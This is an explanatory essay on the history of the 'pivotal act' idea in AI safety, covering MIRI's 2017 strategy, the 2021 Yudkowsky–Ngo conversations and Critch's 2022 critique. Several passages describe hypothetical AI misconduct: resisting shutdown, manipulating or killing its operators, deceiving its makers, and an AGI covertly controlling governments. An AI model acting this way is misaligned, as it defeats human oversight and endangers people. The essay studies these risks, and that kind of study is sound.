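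Yudkowsky counted uploading the researchers as a pivotal act even though the uploads would still have to solve alignment and might fail. His reason was that the outcome would no longer depend on fifty researchers racing the rest of the world at equal speed, because the uploads would have almost unlimited time to check their work. He didn't accept the truckers' argument in this case because the uploads would not exist without the AI, so they would be more than one contribution among many.

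He returned to the deck of cards from his 2006 chapter to make the same point, with red aces for good superintelligences and black aces for bad ones. Uploading the researchers is like a card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red. The game continues, but the players can now expect to win. A card that slows the dealing by 1% isn't pivotal, and neither is one that adds or removes an ordinary card, because the odds stay the same.

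Yudkowsky's card-deck analogy also includes a joker, which permanently prevents anybody from drawing an ace. He described the joker as enormously important but not necessarily good, because it rules out good superintelligence as well as bad. His list of possible pivotal acts includes a milder version, in which a limited AGI prevents all hostile superintelligences, ideally only temporarily and without unacceptable damage.

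Yudkowsky considered a card that raises the share of red aces from 50% to 51% highly desirable but not pivotal. This exclusion is strange by ordinary standards, because if a black ace kills everyone, one percentage point saves about 80 million lives on average. Forty such cards would raise the chance of a red ace from 50% to 90%, as large an improvement as many pivotal acts could offer, yet no single card would qualify. So the definition favours big single steps over many small ones, and Yudkowsky didn't say where between one percentage point and eighty the line falls.

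The central question in *Pivotal act*, for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by limiting it, is which pivotal act an AI could perform even if its other abilities were limited enough to make it much safer to build. Anyone can make a perfectly safe system that performs no pivotal act, and Yudkowsky's examples were Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. But most of the interesting jobs need general intelligence, and doing them safely may require the AI to understand a great deal about what people value. The theorem-prover is weak enough to be fairly safe but has no known use that would save the world. Uploading the researchers could transform the world, but the AI would have to master nanotechnology, which would let it do many other things too.

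### The strategic background of 2017

MIRI put the whole plan together in a fundraising appeal in December 2017. Its senior staff had recently come to expect AGI sooner than before, as they explained in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). In the appeal, MIRI (2017) worked backward from the future it wanted, asking at each step what would most likely have come before, until it reached something people could do immediately.

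1. The aim is a good long-run future for all sentient beings. Nobody can yet say much about what that would be, and anybody who rushed to fix one version of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
2. People therefore need a stable period in which to improve their judgement and solve the alignment problem for fully autonomous AGI.
3. Before a stable period can begin, somebody has to end the acute risk period. The phrase comes from this account.
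4. Ending it will probably take a new technology.
5. The likeliest way to get that technology soon enough is for a task-directed AGI to carry out a small set of concrete science and engineering jobs.
6. For this, developers need a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned AGI with only the abilities those jobs require.
7. To build one, a well-run project needs a lead over its competitors, and its developers need to understand how their system solves problems and what each part of it is working on.
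8. Developers can only have that understanding if they choose early on to pursue kinds of AI that people can understand and align.

In this plan, people would still build a sovereign, but only in the stable period, when they would have time to do it properly. Bensinger later wrote that he expected humanity to eventually build something vaguely like coherent extrapolated volition, after a limited AGI had removed the immediate danger.

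MIRI's own research concerned only the last of the eight steps, and its 2018 research programme continued in that direction. MIRI had abandoned its 2004 plan to launch a superintelligence itself. Some readers missed this, so Bensinger explained in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that the eight steps described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things turned out well, not its organisational plan. The steps gave the likeliest route to success without giving any probability of success. MIRI also thought less likely routes deserved some of the world's effort.

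Other readers had taken "minimal aligned" to mean "minimally aligned", and thought MIRI wanted developers to do as little safety work as possible and then rush to use the AGI. Bensinger replied that developers should make alignment their top priority and also keep the system's abilities to a minimum, because each extra ability is another thing to align and another way to fail. He didn't want them to rely on the system being weak, since a good design should still work, or fail safely, if the AGI turned out much smarter than its makers intended. He preferred an AGI that never searches for solutions to problems its makers don't want solved over one that searches and fails for lack of hardware.

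A commenter pointed out that MIRI had switched from a one-step plan (build a sovereign) to one with at least two steps and had never published its reasons. Bensinger had already explained that some of these topics were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to write an account it felt comfortable publishing.

### What the project would need

MIRI called the leading project in this plan "operationally adequate" if it met several conditions. It would need to prevent theft of its work and be able to keep its research unpublished. It would also need enough money, staff and computing power, and would have to spend heavily on alignment. Its engineers would need what MIRI called security mindset, the habit of designing a system so that they can explain simply why it has no hidden weaknesses, instead of fixing weaknesses as they find them.

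Bensinger explained two further conditions in his clarifications, both concerning the people in charge. "Trustworthy command" meant that the whole chain of command understood how difficult and dangerous alignment is, and that non-technical managers couldn't interfere if the technical leaders needed to delete the code or abandon the project. "Commitment to the common good" meant caring about people alive now and about the very long term, with enough moral humility not to carry out every idea that sounds good.

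Yudkowsky set out conditions for AGI projects in a 2017 document that MIRI released in May 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. According to Bensinger, MIRI had wanted to publish it for years but never managed a revision it was happy with, so he proposed releasing the original draft with reminders of its date. In 2017 MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions. The plan therefore depended on an actor that did not exist. MIRI left open what kind of actor it would be, and thought that anything from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration might build the first AGI.

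In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), a podcast transcript, Yudkowsky said he feared that a careful, aligned AGI might take two years longer to build than a sloppy one. If so, a careful project would need a lead of more than two years over every careless competitor. Bostrom had estimated that leaders in past technology races were typically ahead by between a few months and a few years, so many of their leads would have been too short.

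### Two strawberries on a plate

In the same interview, Yudkowsky described a task that he thought contained almost all the difficulty of alignment. The AI has to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the level of cells, though not of molecules. Yudkowsky had also used a strawberry in *Goal-concept identification* (2016), but only to ask how to tell an AGI that you want a real one and not a plastic one. The 2018 task is much harder because nobody knows how to copy a strawberry cell by cell, so the AI would have to invent new biotechnology. That makes the task a fair stand-in for the science that a pivotal act might need.

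The task raises no deep moral question, but it can still go wrong in many ways. The AI might build other superintelligences to help. It might stop people from switching it off, since it could not make the strawberries while off, or build giant fortresses around the plate to make the result a little more certain. Yudkowsky thought the deeper problem was getting a very advanced AI to pursue any chosen goal at all. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but humans ended up with hundreds of other goals and no explicit wish to do so as widely as possible. He expected training an AI hard on one objective to go wrong in the same way.

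He estimated that the strawberry task already contains 90%, if not 99%, of the work. This doesn't fit easily with the reasons for preferring a genie, because going on to build a sovereign would then add only about a ninth to the effort, or about a hundredth at the higher figure. Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this in his exchange with Christiano, where he gave some probability to the sovereign being only 1% harder. The case for starting with a task then rests more on MIRI's other argument, that people under time pressure shouldn't decide the long-run future. Even a small saving in effort could also matter if the leading project has only a few months to spare.

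Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought the task might be the harder of the two. Commenting on *Six Dimensions*, she argued that what a given agent wants probably has a fairly short mathematical definition, whereas "without undesirable side effects" contains a great deal of hidden complexity about which effects people mind. Yudkowsky answered that humans don't have a tidy set of preferences for an AI to read off. He said developers would have to collect evidence about human wishes while their AI was still weak enough to be safe, then rely on that evidence when the AI was far more intelligent and faced choices nobody had ever considered. A clever enough AI could also fool the people judging its answers. He thought training an AI to accept correction would be much easier.

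### Drexler's services and Bostrom's police

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, took superintelligence seriously but did not expect a leading project to play this part. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), his report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a future with no single dominant system. Drexler started from the fact that AI research consists of tasks that people can automate one at a time. As AI takes over more of them, better AI tools help researchers make still better tools, so progress could become extremely fast without any AI rewriting itself. The result would be a huge collection of services, including services that develop new services, and together they could do anything an AGI could do.

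Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a blog post that explains the report in plain language, gives the example of a superhumanly good translation app that does not have the goal of taking over the world, or even of getting better at translating. Drexler thought that agents with broad goals of their own would offer buyers nothing they couldn't get from such services. He expected that by the time somebody built a dangerous agent, the rest of the world would already have superintelligent abilities. A leader in AI development would then have a hard time imposing anything on the rest of the world, and less reason to try.

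Drexler's picture reduces MIRI's problem but doesn't remove it. He accepted that the services would make dangerous agents easier to build and would strengthen bad actors, so somebody would still have to deal with the second project. Companies now sell AI agents widely, but this doesn't by itself count against him, because he treated agents as one kind of product. He also argued that progress in AI would not need agents, and that claim is harder to defend now that AI agents do a growing share of the leading labs' research.

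In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered dangerous inventions of every kind. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main illustration was a world in which anybody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could try to ban physics or confiscate glass, but the secret would get out, and among billions of people, enough would be willing to blow up a city.

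Bostrom blamed the danger on the "semi-anarchic default condition". States can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global problems when vital security interests are involved, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people wanting mass destruction. He thought stopping technology would also be a catastrophe, since humanity would never develop further. Yudkowsky had a similar reason for not calling the joker good. Bostrom's remaining options were much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance. For the worst inventions, the policing might mean watching everybody in the world in real time, and in some scenarios the system would have to be running before the invention appeared. He considered it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, and offered these arguments to be weighed against the obvious objections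 to such surveillance.

So states would do the preventing, openly and permanently, without needing an AGI. Yudkowsky had put almost the same arrangement, a world government with powerful monitoring, on his borderline list. Bostrom also considered something closer to MIRI's plan. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) suggested that people might prefer ways of developing AI that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use "if necessary, to stabilize the world" when states seemed unlikely to cooperate. The actor might take central control of the dangerous technology, or set up monitoring to catch anyone about to use it destructively. They did not say whether the actor should be a company, a state or a group of states.

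## The 2021 MIRI conversations and the example of melting all GPUs

On 11 November 2021, MIRI (2021) published the log of an online chat from early September in which Yudkowsky answered questions from invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous. Four days later, it began publishing a much longer series of logs in which he argued with researchers from other organisations. The series introduced many readers to pivotal acts, and its first instalment contains the example people now most often associate with the term, melting all GPUs.

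### Chat logs instead of an essay

*Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Ngo, Christiano, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy among the participants. They wrote to one another in private channels that MIRI set up on the chat service Discord. Soares moderated the conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, and he and Ngo wrote summaries between sessions for the others to correct. In *2021 MIRI Conversations*, Bensinger arranged the logs in three parts. The first is mostly between Ngo and Yudkowsky, and the second is mostly between Christiano and Yudkowsky about takeoff. MIRI describes the logs as "deliberately highly unedited and raw".

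In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the anonymous chat, Yudkowsky said the situation looked "incredibly grim" and he had no promising line of research to suggest. He told Ngo he didn't know whether publishing their discussions would help, but it seemed better than continuing to say nothing. MIRI had also struggled for years to finish polished accounts of its strategy, and chat logs needed little polishing.

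The format had drawbacks. Yudkowsky arrived with answers to objections that Ngo had not raised, and he later admitted that he sometimes seemed to dodge Ngo's questions. He asked readers not to summarise the dialogue by naming his main idea, because he had usually brought up a point only when somebody got stuck on it.

### Three months to two years

Ngo and Yudkowsky first talked on 5 September 2021. Even in a best case, where people had already overcome many of the social difficulties, Yudkowsky expected a period of three months to two years in which only a very few groups had AGI. During that time, those groups could decide not to make their systems more intelligent than they could control. After that, he expected that too many others would have the code, and one of them would increase their system's intelligence until it destroyed the world.

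He used "turning up the intelligence" to mean running much the same program on more GPUs and letting it search for longer. He didn't think this would work with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. He expected the first AGI to be more like DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which can look further ahead when it has more computing power. Companies have since improved language models' performance by letting them reason for longer, so these models can now be turned up in a similar way.

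In the anonymous chat, Yudkowsky described how the code for an AGI might spread. DeepMind would build an AGI first, and somebody else would have one within another year. If that was Anthropic, he could imagine it also holding back. But after two years the code would reach Facebook's AI laboratory, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing copies from one another. In one version, the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services would all steal it. China and Russia would sensibly not use it, but France would give it to three French companies.

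Yudkowsky argued that somebody would then have to use those months to stop later groups from destroying the world. He thought this would take an AGI, because if it didn't, people could do it immediately, and he knew of no act that would work without one. He concluded that of the acts powerful enough to work, developers should look for the one that was easiest to align an AGI to perform and needed the least dangerous thinking from it.

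Yudkowsky had said in 2018 that a careful project might take two years longer than a sloppy one to build an AGI. If so, even the longest of his estimated periods would be over by the time the careful project finished.

One of the anonymous guests objected that this sounded like a failure of coordination, since everyone would be safe if nobody built AGI. Yudkowsky replied that no plausible amount of cooperation would be enough. He doubted that even a handful of major governments could stop everybody else unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. Critch reminded him that such pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because people who think cooperation is impossible won't try it. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in a preface to the published log, and added that some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather cooperate than destroy the world.

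### What the GPU example was for

Yudkowsky gave Ngo this example of a powerful enough act: "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs."

An AGI would first have to design the machines that would melt the GPUs. Yudkowsky imagined it starting with proteins, which laboratories can make from a DNA sequence. The proteins would build tiny factories, which would build the machines. The machines would then have to copy themselves, spread through the open air across the planet, and find and melt the GPUs without harming people or vital infrastructure. Limiting the machines to GPUs adds a lot to the difficulty, since a system that can do this could melt almost anything else.

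Yudkowsky had told the anonymous guests that an AGI able to build mature nanotechnology would be enough to save the world, but that humans can't reliably predict what a long DNA sequence will do once a laboratory has made the protein. People therefore couldn't make the plan safe by checking the AGI's designs, and would have to align it by another method first. A reader asked why this would be much harder than making a self-driving car, since the nanomachines could follow simple rules and recognise GPUs. Another replied that the hard part was aligning the AI that designs the nanomachines.

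For these reasons, Yudkowsky told Ngo that melting GPUs was not the easiest act to align and that people should do something else. He used the example to show roughly how much power a pivotal act needs and how far any such act lies outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people can discuss publicly without being dismissed as extreme. If the example outraged anyone, he could also reassure them that he didn't plan to do it. He said he had in mind an act that was easier to align and equally far outside the Overton window, but he didn't say what it was. Readers therefore couldn't judge whether it was easier, and the act he had rejected became the best-known pivotal act.

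In the discussion that followed, he added that the machines would have to keep working after they melted the GPUs. Deploying them would qualify as a pivotal act if they also stopped anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU, because this would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to lift the ban. One reader pointed out that ordinary processors can do some of the same work, and that engineers would study the machines and design chips the machines didn't recognise. The reply was that anyone able to build such machines could also take further steps.

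Another reader expected the nearest government to arrest the team and seize the AGI as soon as the GPUs melted. Yudkowsky agreed, saying he couldn't see how anybody would get into a position to melt them in anything like the present world, even with alignment solved. The closest he could come to a plan was for DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to make an emergency pact with Singapore. The reader doubted that such a small state could keep the AGI from larger ones. Yudkowsky thought this problem looked much less impossible than alignment, but he didn't know how to solve it either.

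### An AI that only writes plans

Ngo agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI looked very difficult, but he doubted that the first useful systems would have to be so dangerous. He suggested that the pivotal act could be for an AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than engineering nanosystems, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He argued that anyone who could align an AI well enough for that could have carried out some other pivotal act sooner, with less alignment.

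Ngo also thought that an AI might understand the world much better than people do while having few goals of its own. He argued that GPT-3 could do some reasoning without pursuing much of anything, and that training a network on scientific questions does not reward it for seeking power the way evolution rewarded humans. Yudkowsky replied that a system trained to drive red cars very well would almost certainly be good at driving blue ones, even if it had never seen one. In the same way, evolution rewarded humans for chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting abilities also let them build nuclear power plants. He thought that people could in principle make a system that could drive red cars but not blue ones, but that the first successful training methods wouldn't produce one and nobody would have time to find out how.

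When they met again on 8 September, Ngo proposed an AI that writes plans for people to read and carry out. Yudkowsky answered that the danger depends on how hard the AI has to work to find the plan, whoever carries it out. He said that a one-line program telling Ngo to go and save the world would be a perfectly safe planner. But to find a plan that people couldn't have found, he argued, an AI has to understand many complicated things and steer through them, and people would have trouble telling whether it was steering where they wanted. He granted that an AI that solved only hypothetical problems would be somewhat safer, if anyone could build one, but said that someone could make it dangerous again by giving it the real world as its hypothetical.

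Ngo then asked whether training could produce an AI that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designs nanosystems is lethal if it spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

Soares compared a good plan to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target. The laser needs ways to refocus in fog and to correct its course when it meets a mirror. Switching the AI off is like the fog, and changing its goal is like the mirror. The AI's makers would want it to overcome every obstacle except these two.

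Much of this argument rests on analogies, and Yudkowsky said several times that he didn't know how to convey the reasoning behind them. Later that month, Ngo wrote that he had found the argument less convincing than he had expected. Ngo had also objected that talking about pivotal acts "builds in doom by default". He didn't elaborate, but the definition excludes anything that helps only a little, so it rules out a solution made up of many modest improvements. Yudkowsky offered to discuss this, since he thought many people were optimistic because they expected less dangerous uses of AGI to be enough. They decided to keep to one subject, and Ngo agreed to argue in terms of pivotal acts for now.

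### What governments could do

Ngo suggested two acts that depended on governments. The first was to monitor every potential AGI project so closely that the United States and China could work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. The second was to give important decision-makers such compelling evidence of the danger that they would hold back progress. Yudkowsky replied that governments would never agree to monitoring strict enough to work once the know-how had spread. He asked why, if it could work, people shouldn't do it immediately, since it involved so little AI, but added that nobody should try because it would backfire. He took the second suggestion to mean building an AI with superhuman powers of manipulation, which he considered about the worst ability to try to align.

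That answer doesn't cover evidence that can appear without a brilliant AI, such as an unfinished system caught deceiving its makers. In a document dated 25 September, Ngo wrote that he expected such examples to accumulate and make the case for alignment much stronger. To estimate how much governments would have to do, he also compared various policies with past efforts.

| Policy | Effort Ngo thought it would take |
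|---|---|
| The US and China stop any other country from becoming a leader in AI | About as much as banning chemical and biological weapons |
| The US and China ban AIs above a certain level of autonomy | About as much as the fight against climate change |
| The US and China launch a joint AGI project in good faith | About as much as the Apollo programme |

Ngo called these "wild speculations". Yudkowsky thought the estimate for the first policy was wholly wrong and put its difficulty closer to that of the First World War. He argued that countries gave up chemical weapons because people hated them and nobody was making a fortune from them, whereas many US allies profit from AI and would give it up only under threat of military action. He also found it strange that Ngo rated the joint project the most difficult, because it needs the consent of only two countries.

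Shulman agreed that banning AI would be much harder than banning chemical weapons, but he pointed out that all the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain, which depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print the circuits. China had spent tens of billions of dollars trying to copy the chain without success. Shulman estimated that if ASML disappeared, the rest of the world would fail to replace it within two years but succeed within ten. Yudkowsky found this reasonable and shifted his view somewhat, saying that controlling AI chips might take only an effort on the scale of the First World War rather than the Second. He worried that other countries would build their own factories, and that stopping them would mean firing missiles at former allies.

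Here Yudkowsky came closest to describing a useful act that people could perform without AGI. MIRI's later proposals for an international halt also depend on controlling chips.

Ngo expected governments and wider society to put about as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into fighting COVID. He thought an effort on the scale of climate policy was plausible but not likely. By his estimates, that much effort would be enough for the first policy but probably not for the other two. He concluded that he had been too optimistic about governance when the debate began, and that the risk from AI was higher than he had believed.

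### Could a limited AI invent nanotechnology?

MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the last logs in the series and invited readers to ask the participants questions on LessWrong. In one of these logs, Ngo and Yudkowsky again discussed whether an AI with only shallow understanding could do the science that a pivotal act needs. If it could, developers might get the benefits of nanotechnology without building anything that could take over the world.

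Ngo argued that AI would do science better than a person of low intelligence before it became an AGI. Such a person still has general intelligence, which Yudkowsky believed chimpanzees lack. Ngo said it would be a surprising coincidence if the limit on how well AI could do science without general intelligence fell in the narrow gap between that person and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that the limit was lower. He thought GPT-3 was rearranging sentences about science, and that even large amounts of this would not produce a discovery.

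Ngo asked which mental steps inventing nanotechnology would require. Yudkowsky was reluctant to help AI developers, but he mentioned abandoning the assumptions behind earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a problem, and working out which questions to ask. The AI would have to do this in areas where generating enough training examples would be impractical. He asked why a system that could do all this would not also notice that the world contains humans. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could do only a small part of this because it can't invent new concepts.

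Ngo found this fairly persuasive. It made him more sympathetic to the idea of a sudden jump in ability, but also led him to expect AGI to take longer, leaving more time to use narrow systems in clever ways. Both men thought mathematics was shallower than science, and Yudkowsky had written in September that he could easily imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the end of the world, so such a proof can't settle their disagreement. General models now write software and carry out long tasks, which fits Yudkowsky's analogy about cars better than Ngo's picture of an AI that understands a great deal and does little. But they have also become very useful in research without yet causing the catastrophe Yudkowsky feared.

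They also disagreed about how encouraging the history of nuclear weapons was. Ngo imagined a Yudkowsky of the 1930s predicting that, thirty years after the first bomb, people would be able to build one in their backyards. Yudkowsky agreed that the world had handled nuclear weapons surprisingly well, but he thought this was partly because few countries could mine uranium or build the centrifuges to enrich it. He would have been more cheerful about a few great powers controlling AGI if a more powerful AGI produced no more wealth, if better software couldn't reduce the hardware it needed, and if its makers could see clearly which setting would destroy the world.

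Any plan to control chips has to account for improvements in software. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a fixed task 44-fold in seven years. At that rate, if training a dangerous system takes 10,000 chips today, it will take about 230 in seven years, and inspectors will have to find much smaller installations. Yudkowsky thought governments might keep control for those seven years, if AGI had the other features he wanted. But after a larger change in methods, they might have to control individual GPUs.

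Shulman also pointed out that verification had worked under the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The ban on biological weapons failed, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it. But that treaty had no provisions for verification, because the great powers didn't care much about the weapons.

Soares thought two main questions still divided them. One was whether AI systems would acquire a deep, general intelligence that quickly made them dangerous, before safer systems had ended the acute risk period. The other was how easily people could end that period with politics or with AI that wasn't dangerous. Ngo said his next step was probably to come up with governance plans he was excited about, and that this would take quite a long time.

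### How "pivotal" came to mean only good acts

The logs also confused readers about the word "pivotal". One reader brought up launching a nuclear weapon at every chip factory on Earth. Yudkowsky said this would not be pivotal, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation or find algorithms good enough to run an AGI on old GPUs. The reader answered that if AI was going to kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give researchers 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment.

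Bensinger explained that Yudkowsky was using the term in a technical sense, and quoted the Arbital article. But the article still used the original definition, which covered catastrophes as well as successes. In the conversations Bensinger had seen, people who used "pivotal" were usually asking about good acts that would end the acute risk period. He found the older sense confusing because he thought it was drastically easier to destroy the world than to save it. If destroying it counted, the answer to "What is the easiest pivotal act?" would be useless to anyone trying to help. Yudkowsky had proposed "pivotal achievement" for the good kind, but few people used it, and it still contained the ambiguous word "pivotal".

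Yudkowsky agreed to let Bensinger change the article, and Bensinger did so on 16 November 2021, the day after the first conversation appeared. The revised article defined a pivotal act as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. It used "existential catastrophe" for the corresponding disasters and "astronomically significant event" for both kinds together. After the change, a reader considered bombing every chip factory a borderline case.

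The narrower sense made it easier to ask how hard it would be to save the world and what kind of AI could do it. But it left MIRI without a short way to make one of its central points, that an AI able to save the world could probably destroy it too. Arbital had defined an "advanced agent" as roughly an AI capable enough to cause a pivotal event of either kind. Bensinger was content to call such an AI "AGI", though not everyone who uses that term means a system able to save or destroy the world.

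The new definition also makes "pivotal act" a term of approval. If a company melts its rivals' GPUs and starts a war that leaves everyone worse off, it has not performed a pivotal act, whatever it intended. Critics of such plans therefore have to talk about attempts or intentions, as Critch did in the title of his post the following April.

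## The April 2022 argument against planning a pivotal act

Critch published *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* on 19 April 2022, five months after MIRI released the first of its conversations. He had left MIRI for academia in about 2017 and knew the people he was arguing with. Most were effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, or members of the LessWrong community.

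Critch had heard dozens of people argue that the best way, or the only way, to prevent human extinction was to help a careful team build an aligned AGI and use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. Some were joking. People at events would tell him that one AI company or another should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI, then say they didn't mean it when he pressed them. But at least a dozen were serious. They told him that shutting down the rivals was the only moral thing to do, and that it had to be done by force because otherwise it wouldn't happen.

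He thought these people were a minority and was relieved that the leading AI companies did not seem to agree with them. The jokes worried him too, because they might badly frighten an outsider who couldn't tell that someone was exaggerating.

### The step Critch rejected

Critch defines force broadly enough to include breaking into competitors' computers, destroying their hardware, manipulating the public against them, and making threats. Yudkowsky's GPU-melting machines would count, and so would an AI-generated media campaign that got a rival closed down, even if the closure was legal.

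Critch accepted both premises of the argument he criticized, that a badly aligned AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody will probably build one if other projects keep running. But those premises don't settle who has to stop the other projects, or how. The conclusion that the first group with a safe AGI should use it to destroy the others' hardware follows only if nobody else will stop those projects in time, and Critch thought people were taking it for granted that nobody would.

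One commenter replied that these people weren't committing a fallacy, but were just much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading global institutions to act. This is a fair description of Yudkowsky, at least, who had defended the missing premise, that no plausible amount of cooperation would be enough, at length in the 2021 conversations. If he was right, the argument isn't missing a step.

Critch proposed that a company instead show the surprising abilities of its unfinished systems to "neutral-but-influential outsiders", who could then help bring in regulation before anyone had AGI. He expected companies to contribute advice and infrastructure, but he didn't think one company had to do all the work or make all the judgement calls.

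The commenter who defended the pessimists also objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who talk about pivotal acts usually imagine a world like the present one, in which they fear extinction from AI and most organisations don't. Telling them that the problem is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't get the United Nations to care. So Critch's proposal depends on whether worried people can persuade anybody with enough power to act before AGI arrives. Critch had written that there were many viable options for regulating AI, and another reader asked him for three examples. In June, Critch returned to the subject with *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which divides the work among many people and institutions.

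### Who should hold the off switch

Critch accepted shutting down AI projects by force in some cases. He separated two ideas, which he labelled A for "Alright" and B for "Bad". Idea A is that humanity should develop ways of disabling AI hardware quickly in an emergency, such as an AGI that has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country building one unsafely. He preferred tools that affect only the hardware to explosives or mass brainwashing. Idea B is that AGI companies should plan to build these tools.

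Using such a tool on another country's computers would still be an attack on that country, so the difference between A and B is who decides to do it. Critch first described the alternative as "legitimate" regulation. A commenter objected that the word combines several separate claims. During the pandemic, for example, people could say that a new COVID test didn't work, that regulators hadn't approved it, or that their boss wouldn't let them make it, and calling the test illegitimate suggests all three. Critch said this was his favourite feedback and changed the passage to call for regulation by "a broader base of consensual actors".

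Yudkowsky replied that Idea A sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He told Critch to go and do it, or even just to get a ban on gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them deadlier or more infectious. Yudkowsky thought that such a ban should be vastly simpler to achieve. Critch answered that, as an observer outside the universe, he might bet against Idea A succeeding, as Yudkowsky would, but that he didn't think it productive to give up on mainstream institutions. He had told Yudkowsky in 2021 that people who think cooperation is impossible won't try it.

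A reader suggested combining the two ideas. A company would build a safe AGI, try to persuade governments to shut down dangerous projects, and shut them down itself only if the governments refused. Another reader found this reasonable, but replied that the company would have to decide when to stop waiting for the governments, and that it might stop so early that the plan would be the same as Idea B. The company might also use its AGI to persuade the governments, and if the AGI were persuasive enough, this could go from ordinary lobbying to controlling the governments behind the scenes.

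### The cost of having the plan

Some of the harms Critch described come from carrying out a pivotal act. Invading other people's property to destroy their equipment is already dangerous, and doing it on an AGI's instructions is more dangerous because the AGI might be deceiving its makers or misaligned in ways they don't understand.

The other harms come from intending to carry out the act, and they begin years before it, whether or not the company ever builds an AGI. The company needs staff who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which then don't want to work with them. As the company grows and people come and go, its staff no longer all know one another, and a new employee who doubts the plan starts to look like an outsider who might betray it. If the company obtains a powerful technology,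 its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them or defend themselves.

Competitors will also hear of the plan, if only because employees change jobs. They may fear being physically hurt if an attack on their hardware goes wrong. They also stand to lose any say over the future, including the chance to try their own ideas about safety. Critch therefore expected them to race harder and take more risks.

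A small example shows how the plan encourages racing. Suppose two equally capable companies could each build an AGI that has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Each company values a future shaped by its own AGI at 100, a future shaped by its rival's at 90, and extinction at 0. Only one AGI ever gets built, because the first will either kill everyone or shut down the other project. A company that leaves the race to its rival gets an expected value of 0.9 × 90 = 81. If it joins, it wins half the time and gets 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. Joining would still be better if it valued its rival's future at 99.

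If nobody shuts anybody down and both companies race, both build an AGI and humanity survives only 81% of the time. Each company can then expect 0.81 × 95, or about 77, which is less than the 81 it could expect by staying out. The shutdown plan protects everyone from a second dangerous AGI, but it also removes the second company's reason to stay out. The example assumes that racing doesn't make each AGI more dangerous. If racing raised the risk from 10% to 15%, joining would be worth slightly less than staying out even with the shutdown plan.

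One commenter doubted that such plans make much difference, because AI companies already had more than enough reasons to race. Whether that's right depends on how much of their hurry comes from fear of one another rather than from money and prestige. Another commenter suggested a contract in which every company would promise to stop if the first to succeed asked it to, and the winner would promise to treat the others well. The winner would then need force only against companies that refused to sign. The contract would remove much of their fear of one another, but only among companies that trust the winner to keep its promise.

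### When the plan stops paying

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% if nobody plans a pivotal act, and that planning one has a 20% chance of removing the danger completely. In the other 80% of cases, the act fails or never happens, and the plan has made the world more dangerous through racing, mistrust and rash decisions. If the plan adds *d* to the risk in those cases, the total risk is 0.8 × (0.5 + *d*), which equals the original 50% when *d* is 12.5 percentage points. The plan therefore increases the total risk if it raises the risk in those cases above 62.5%.

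More generally, if the original risk is *b* and the plan's chance of success is *s*, the plan increases the overall risk when the added risk exceeds *bs*/(1 − *s*).

| Risk without the plan | Most it can add if it has a 5% chance of success | Most it can add if it has a 20% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 2.6 points | 12.5 points |
| 90% | 4.7 points | No limit, because only 10 points are left to add |

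People who think catastrophe is unlikely should therefore reject the plan even if its side effects are small. For somebody who is nearly certain of catastrophe, the side effects hardly matter, because the plan can't make things much worse. In the last case in the table, the total risk would fall from 90% to 80% even if every failure killed everybody. So two people can agree about everything Critch wrote on staff culture and fear and still disagree about the plan, because their estimates of the danger differ. The calculation includes only catastrophe, though, and a war or a lasting dictatorship would be an additional harm.

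John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made the most popular criticism in the comments. He argued in part that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them to the problems with getting all the major governments to act together. Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act without counting the effects of planning it beforehand. Wentworth said he had counted them, and thought that aiming to act alone made success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for other people's reactions.

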